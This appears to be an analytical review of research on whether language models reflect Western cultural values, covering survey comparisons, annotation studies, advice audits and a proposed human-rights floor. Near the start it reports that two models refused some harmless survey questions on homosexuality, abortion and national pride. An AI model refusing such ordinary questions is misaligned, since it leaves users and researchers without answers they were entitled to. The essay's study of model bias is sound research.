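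The Western lean appeared again. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in the self-expression half, including the four Chinese ones. The friendly and combative tones pushed the models farther in that direction on average, so the neutral tone did not create the lean. On the other axis, the models ranged from strongly traditional to strongly secular. These results support a claim about models as a group but give little reason to trust a statement such as "GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands". All the questions were in English, so the results don't show whether the Chinese models would lean the same way in Chinese.

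Two models had no position because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 versions, and AceGPT did not answer about national pride. Views on these subjects differ strongly between countries, and companies train models to be careful with them, so a questionnaire may lose some of its most informative answers as that training improves.

### Answers that match no population

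Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, reject the debate's assumption that a model's answers resemble some group of people, even one that is hard to identify. They agree that models are poor substitutes for survey respondents, but they attribute this to what they call "machine bias" rather than to models speaking for one social group. They found that a model's answers on any one topic are strongly biased and vary little, and that the direction of the bias changes at random from topic to topic. On this view, a model might resemble Swedes on religion, Mexicans on work and nobody on trust, and an average over all topics would hide this.

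Libovický provides separate evidence for the idea by looking at how answers correlate. In human surveys, for example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, then measured how much the whole pattern differed between populations. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the models were between 1.17 and 2.13 from Americans. The Mistral setup that best matched Americans' average answers was 1.62 from them, so a model can match the averages while combining opinions in a way that no population in the study does.

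However, random bias can't explain all the results. If the direction of the bias varied randomly by topic, different sets of questions should match models to different populations, but Atari and colleagues' six sets gave similar results. Models from several companies and countries have also leaned towards self-expression. But machine bias fits GPT's position as an outlier on some of Atari and colleagues' scales. The evidence is most consistent with a mixture, in which models share a lean towards WEIRD answers and also make errors of their own that resemble no one's opinions.

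### From answers to choices

Even a perfectly stable answer would only show what a model says about itself when asked. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "response-behavior gap" for the difference between what a model says and what it does. People have this gap too. For example, several studies suggest that professional ethicists behave no more ethically than others.

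*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in ten models, five American and five Chinese. The models filled in a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and independence. They then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit posts, where each action expressed one of the values. The correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 Americans who did a shorter version. A questionnaire is thus a weak guide to the choices of both people and models, and only slightly weaker for models.

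Rewording the instructions also changed the choices less than the questionnaire scores, by an average of 2.5% compared with 9.3%. The ten models, American and Chinese, chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair. Their average also had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the 47 Americans. Part of this agreement may come from the options, which GPT-4o and a Qwen model wrote. If the action that expresses a desire for power is usually bad advice, almost everyone will avoid it. Without participants from other countries, the result can't show whether the models' choices are distinctively American or common in other countries too.

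In an April 2026 audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared the advice AI models gave across ten countries. The audit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts were in English or the local language, and some stated the user's country. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark for each country, based on the World Values Survey, from the scores.

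| Country | Average score of the advice | Average survey benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.43 |

Across all ten countries, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. Japan was the only country where it was less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. But the advice to Japanese users scored almost the same as the advice to Nigerians, and the gaps differ so much mainly because the benchmarks do.

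The benchmarks are the weakest part of the audit. The audit describes the survey's question 71 as a measure of authority, 75 of gender roles, 45 of divorce and 31 of obedience. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, question 71 is about confidence in the government, 75 is about confidence in universities, 45 is about greater respect for authority, and 31 is about whether men make better business executives than women. These four questions supply the benchmark for eight of the ten dilemmas. If the data came from the questions listed, the audit compared advice about an unhappy marriage with opinions on authority. It may be that only the question numbers are wrong, but China has the most deferential score possible on "authority", as one would expect if the data measured confidence in the government.

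Japan's benchmark is also exactly 5.00, the top of the scale, for four dilemmas. A national average can reach 5.00 only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, so the scores probably result from how the audit rescaled the data. Since no advice can score above 5, Japan's gap on those dilemmas could never be positive. This ceiling may largely explain the reversal that the audit presents as evidence of a stereotype.

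The scores for the models' advice do not depend on the survey, but they have other weaknesses. The two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, and their instructions named the user's country, which could have influenced their scores. No human rated the answers. In several dilemmas, the user's wishes are also clear. The newly married woman says she doesn't want to give up her career, and the person with severe anxiety says they need help. An adviser in Lagos might well support them too. To find out, researchers would have to give the same dilemmas to people in Nigeria, India and Japan and compare their advice with the models'.

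## Whose judgements models match, and whose values should count

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on simpler questions. They had people around the world judge the same examples as a model and measured how closely the judgements agreed, so the models did not have to describe their own values.

Social scientists use "positionality" to mean the outlook a person has because of their background and experience. Santy and colleagues apply the term to datasets and models too, because the people who build them decide which language to use, which examples to include and whom to ask for labels. In their hypothetical example, Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, works less well for an Indian user than for an American one because it can miss insults such as "presstitute", which Indians use for journalists.

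### Comparing judgements

The study used two existing datasets. Social Chemistry lists everyday actions, such as telling a woman what to do, with labels for how acceptable they are. Dynahate contains short texts labelled as hate speech or not. Santy and colleagues chose 300 difficult examples from each. The original annotators expected the public to be evenly split on the chosen actions, and most of the hateful texts were subtle. Groups probably disagree more on these examples than on ordinary ones.

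The annotators, 1,096 unpaid volunteers from 87 countries, gave 16,299 ratings through a website that showed them how their answers compared with an AI's and other people's. For each group of people, the researchers averaged the ratings of each example, then correlated the averages with the dataset's labels and the outputs of several models, including GPT-4. They grouped countries into the cultural regions of the World Values Survey.

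| Where people grew up | Ratings of actions | Match with Social Chemistry | Match with GPT-4 | Ratings of texts | Match with Dynahate | Match with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | .76 | .74 | 4,025 | .70 | .41 |
| Confucian | 528 | .75 | .74 | 154 | .47 | .52 |
| Baltic | 140 | .73 | .71 | 54 | .38 | .46 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | .65 | .67 | 387 | .40 | .34 |
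| African-Islamic | 316 | .54 | .47 | 234 | .39 | .25 |
| Latin American | 281 | .45 | .47 | 65 | .39 | .17 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models mostly match Western, White, college-educated and younger people. The table only partly supports this. On social acceptability, GPT-4 matched people raised in Confucian countries, a group that includes China and Japan, exactly as well as people raised in English-speaking ones, and it matched Protestant Europe less well than either. GPT-4's correlation with Muslims was .72, almost the same as with Christians (.73), although its correlation with the African-Islamic region was only .47.

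Datasets tended to match volunteers who resembled their annotators. Dynahate's annotators were mostly young, White, British women, and its labels matched White volunteers and native English speakers best. But the evidence is weak. Native English speakers also matched every model better than other volunteers did, and Social Chemistry's labels matched volunteers in their twenties (.74) better than those in their thirties (.66), even though its annotators were mainly in their thirties.

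### What few ratings do to a correlation

People raised in English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per action, while Latin Americans gave fewer than one. Individual quirks mostly cancel out in an average of 28 ratings but remain in a single rating, where they lower its correlation with anything else. So a small group can seem to disagree with a model more than it does.

A rough calculation, which is not in Santy and colleagues' paper, shows how large this effect could be. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects the group's common view and not the individual. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

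R = 0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1))

and the correlation a researcher observes is the true one multiplied by √R. Suppose both groups truly agree with GPT-4 at .76. With 28 ratings per action, R is 0.95 and the observed correlation is .74. With one rating, R is 0.4 and the observed correlation is .48. The real figures were .74 and .47, so noise alone could produce the whole gap.

The value of 0.4 is plausible, since a standard measure of agreement among the raters in each region ranged from .20 to .51. But the calculation assumes that the Latin American ratings were spread evenly across actions, and they probably weren't, because the website deliberately showed volunteers some examples that others from their group had already rated. The paper also doesn't mark the .47 correlation as statistically significant, which suggests that it was based on about 75 actions or fewer, since with more it would pass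 even the paper's strict threshold. If the 281 ratings covered 75 actions, each had nearly four ratings, and a true correlation of .76 would appear as about .64. Noise would then explain a little over a third of the gap.

The Baltic group gave half as many ratings as Latin America and still reached .71, so few ratings don't always mean a low score. Single ratings with a reliability of 0.4 couldn't reach .71 even if the group agreed with GPT-4 perfectly. Volunteers gave 18 ratings each on average, so the Baltic figure may rest on about eight people and the Latin American one on about fifteen. With so few people, the scores depend heavily on who happened to visit the website.

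Results for ethnic groups within the United States are also inconsistent. Santy and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of hate speech matched Asian Americans about as well as White Americans, while researchers using other datasets found the best match with White people. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) compared two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 219,359 ratings from five datasets, including Santy and colleagues' own. The only ethnic or gender gap that held in all five was a closer match with White than with Black annotators.

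Alipour and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model would exactly match an individual annotator's rating. Ethnicity, gender and the choice of dataset explained only about 1.5% of the variation. This rose to about 21% when they added how offensive the annotator found the text, how much annotators disagreed about it, how easily the annotator took offence and how typical the annotator was of their group. The gap between White and Black annotators remained. Because this test used individual ratings instead of averages, the small number of Black annotators can't have produced the gap in the way described above.

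Surveys give more reliable country averages than a volunteer website, where an average can depend on a handful of people. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) had 20 models rate 23 moral topics for 64 countries and compared the ratings with survey answers. The correlation was about .82 for Western countries and .61 for the rest. The ratings measure how well the models know each country's morals, not how they answer by default.

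### Why resemblance does not settle the question

Even if perfect measurements showed that models agree most with educated people in rich countries, it would not follow that they ought to agree with someone else. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites the philosopher David Hume on the difficulty of getting from what is to what ought to be, and presents its own study of models' values as purely descriptive. People also don't always prefer the answers that most resemble their own group's. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), annotators from several cultures chose between morals that people and models had drawn from stories. They favoured the moral from their own culture when both were written by people, but they preferred a model's moral to a person's in every condition, even though the models' morals varied less across languages than people's did.

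The gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't justify the present defaults either. Anyone who wants to keep or change them needs a further argument.

Santy and colleagues argue that a hate speech filter imposes one standard on everyone who posts, including people who had no part in setting it. If the standard comes from one part of the world, they warn, the result could be "a new kind of colonialism in the digital age". They recommend recruiting annotators from many backgrounds, recording who they are, and publishing each person's labels instead of only the majority label. They also argue that a system need not work for everyone, because a community may be better served by a tool built for it, and they point to datasets and models made for African languages.

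Atari and colleagues likewise want companies to diversify their training text and annotators. The best reason to start with these changes is that later fixes depend on them. For example, a model told to answer as an Ethiopian can draw only on what its training text contains about Ethiopia.

Even with a more varied pool of raters, someone has to decide how to combine their answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that training on human feedback usually reduces everyone's preferences to a single score, which the model learns to raise. If 60% of a perfectly representative pool prefer one answer about divorce, the other 40% may have no influence on what the model says. Someone also has to decide whether to count each country equally or each person equally. Counting each person equally would give India and China far more weight than all of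 Europe. Publishing individual labels, as Santy and colleagues suggest, at least lets developers see the disagreement and train a model to present more than one view.

### Adapting to the country or the person

Another answer is to let the model adapt to its users instead of looking for one set of values. The best argument for this is that models' default answers suit some users better than others. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested three families of open models on norms from 75 countries. When the models were given no cultural information, their answers fitted the documented norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. When the prompt named the country and correctly stated its norm, the gap fell to between 1 and 3 points. A Kenyan may therefore have to explain a local custom to get a suitable answer, while an Australian does not.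 A model that adapted by itself would remove that burden.

A country's average answer doesn't represent the views of many people who live there. Two of the ten questions behind the cultural map ask whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and in many countries the average answer is strongly disapproving. A model that matched those averages would repeat that disapproval to a gay teenager or a woman considering an abortion. Zhou and colleagues give a starker example from the World Values Survey: 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. A model that matched Tajik opinion more closely on that question would give a worse answer.

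A defender of adaptation can reasonably reply that knowing a norm is different from endorsing it. A model could tell the teenager what most people around them believe, and what risks they might face, without agreeing. But the tests of cultural alignment described so far reward only a matching answer. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which trains models to generate cultural norms as a basis for advice, warns that a common practice is not an obligation and may conflict with a person's wishes or perpetuate discrimination. It recommends letting users challenge a norm or decline advice based on it.

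Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested models on scenarios in which someone's preference went against a local custom, such as starting a meal in India while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. The models were more likely to favour the preference in Western and Latin American settings, and more likely to enforce the custom in most of Asia and the Middle East. Adapting to local customs in this way gives an American more freedom to be unusual than it gives an Indian. Yet when people in five countries judged the scenarios, they agreed with one another least about their own country. The models could match the majority's choice but not how divided people were, and their best correlation with human uncertainty was .24.

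Adapting models to individuals avoids treating a country as uniform. The main evidence on whether this works comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked them what they wanted from AI, and had them rate answers from 21 models. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these data to predict which answers people would prefer. Information about the individual improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of general preferences improved them by 1.11.

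Chen and colleagues still found stable differences in what individuals want, especially in how much they value longer answers, but half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to measure their preferences well. What people say they want also seems to last. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed some of the same participants the instructions they had written for an AI nearly two years earlier, and 92% still agreed with them. Asking users what they want may therefore work better than guessing from a few ratings. People who asked for shorter answers did reward brevity in their ratings, but participants' rankings of broad qualities such as creativity or safety did little to predict which features of an answer they would reward.

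### A floor of human rights

Limiting how far models adapt to local values could protect people from the majority around them. Under such a limit, a model could vary its advice on religion, family or manners, but it could never endorse violence against wives or deny that women and men have equal rights. Human rights are a natural choice for the limit because they already have some standing across cultures. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and governments in Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa have since adopted their own charters with many of the same principles.

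OpenAI has a similar policy. Its *Our approach to localization* describes human rights as "paramount" to the company's mission and does not let local versions override the binding rules for its models. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out those rules, makes an exception for compliance with the law. That exception could matter a good deal in countries where the law conflicts with human rights charters.

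Zhou and colleagues tested whether models that are less WEIRD conflict with human rights more often. They took their five models' answers to the World Values Survey and had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge each one against every article of the Universal Declaration and the three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judges said so. These are the percentages of answers that violated at least one article:

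| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| African | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures are percentage-point differences from GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. Compared with GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, the difference is 1.7 points for BLOOM and 0.1 for Qwen. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, which could have many causes besides its closeness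 to Western opinion.

The scoring has problems too. One question asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", without naming a country. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But reporting that a government blocks its opponents doesn't violate anyone's rights, and in some countries the answer would be true. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling their disagreements, and found that the judges were right 91% of the time. Since only about one answer in seven was a violation, a judge that never found any would have been right about 86% of the time.

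The survey data support the worry better than the model comparison does. On the statements Zhou and colleagues give as examples, people in less WEIRD countries more often gave the answer the judges flagged. So a model that copied those countries' average answers would sometimes conflict with the charters, whether or not BLOOM does.

Someone still has to interpret a human rights floor. The two researchers who checked the sample disagreed on 12% of the answers, mostly about gender equality and discrimination. For example, they were unsure whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference. Cultures disagree about many of the same subjects, so writing "human rights" into a model's rules moves part of the dispute to how those rights are interpreted. A floor also offers little guidance on questions that no charter settles, such as whether to leave ageing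 parents for a job abroad.

### What people ask for

Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how important it is that an AI reflects their own values. The average was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Participants also rated the importance of being factual, well written and helpful, and each of these averaged between 86 and 90. Many people seem to care less about whether a model shares their values than about the quality of its answers.

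Participants also wrote a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others find offensive. People disagreed more openly about safety rules. Of the 11% who mentioned them, about two-thirds wanted them and almost a quarter opposed them, often as censorship.

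The most common objection, from 18% of participants, was to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. These participants disagreed about the direction of the bias, with one complaining of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one.

These answers are only a partial guide to what the world wants. All the participants were English-speaking workers on an online research platform, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. They wrote about 40 words each, so a value they didn't mention may not have come to mind. Two people who sorted the same replies agreed only moderately. The study found some regional differences, such as fewer requests for truthfulness from Latin Americans, but it was not designed to test them and covered few countries outside the West in any depth.

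Still, the dislike of being influenced suggests a way to narrow the dispute. On abortion or arranged marriage, a model can set out the main positions, say who holds them and leave the decision to the user. It then has less need to take a position, though someone must still choose which views to include and how to describe them. A hate speech filter can't do this, because it has to either remove a post or leave it up.
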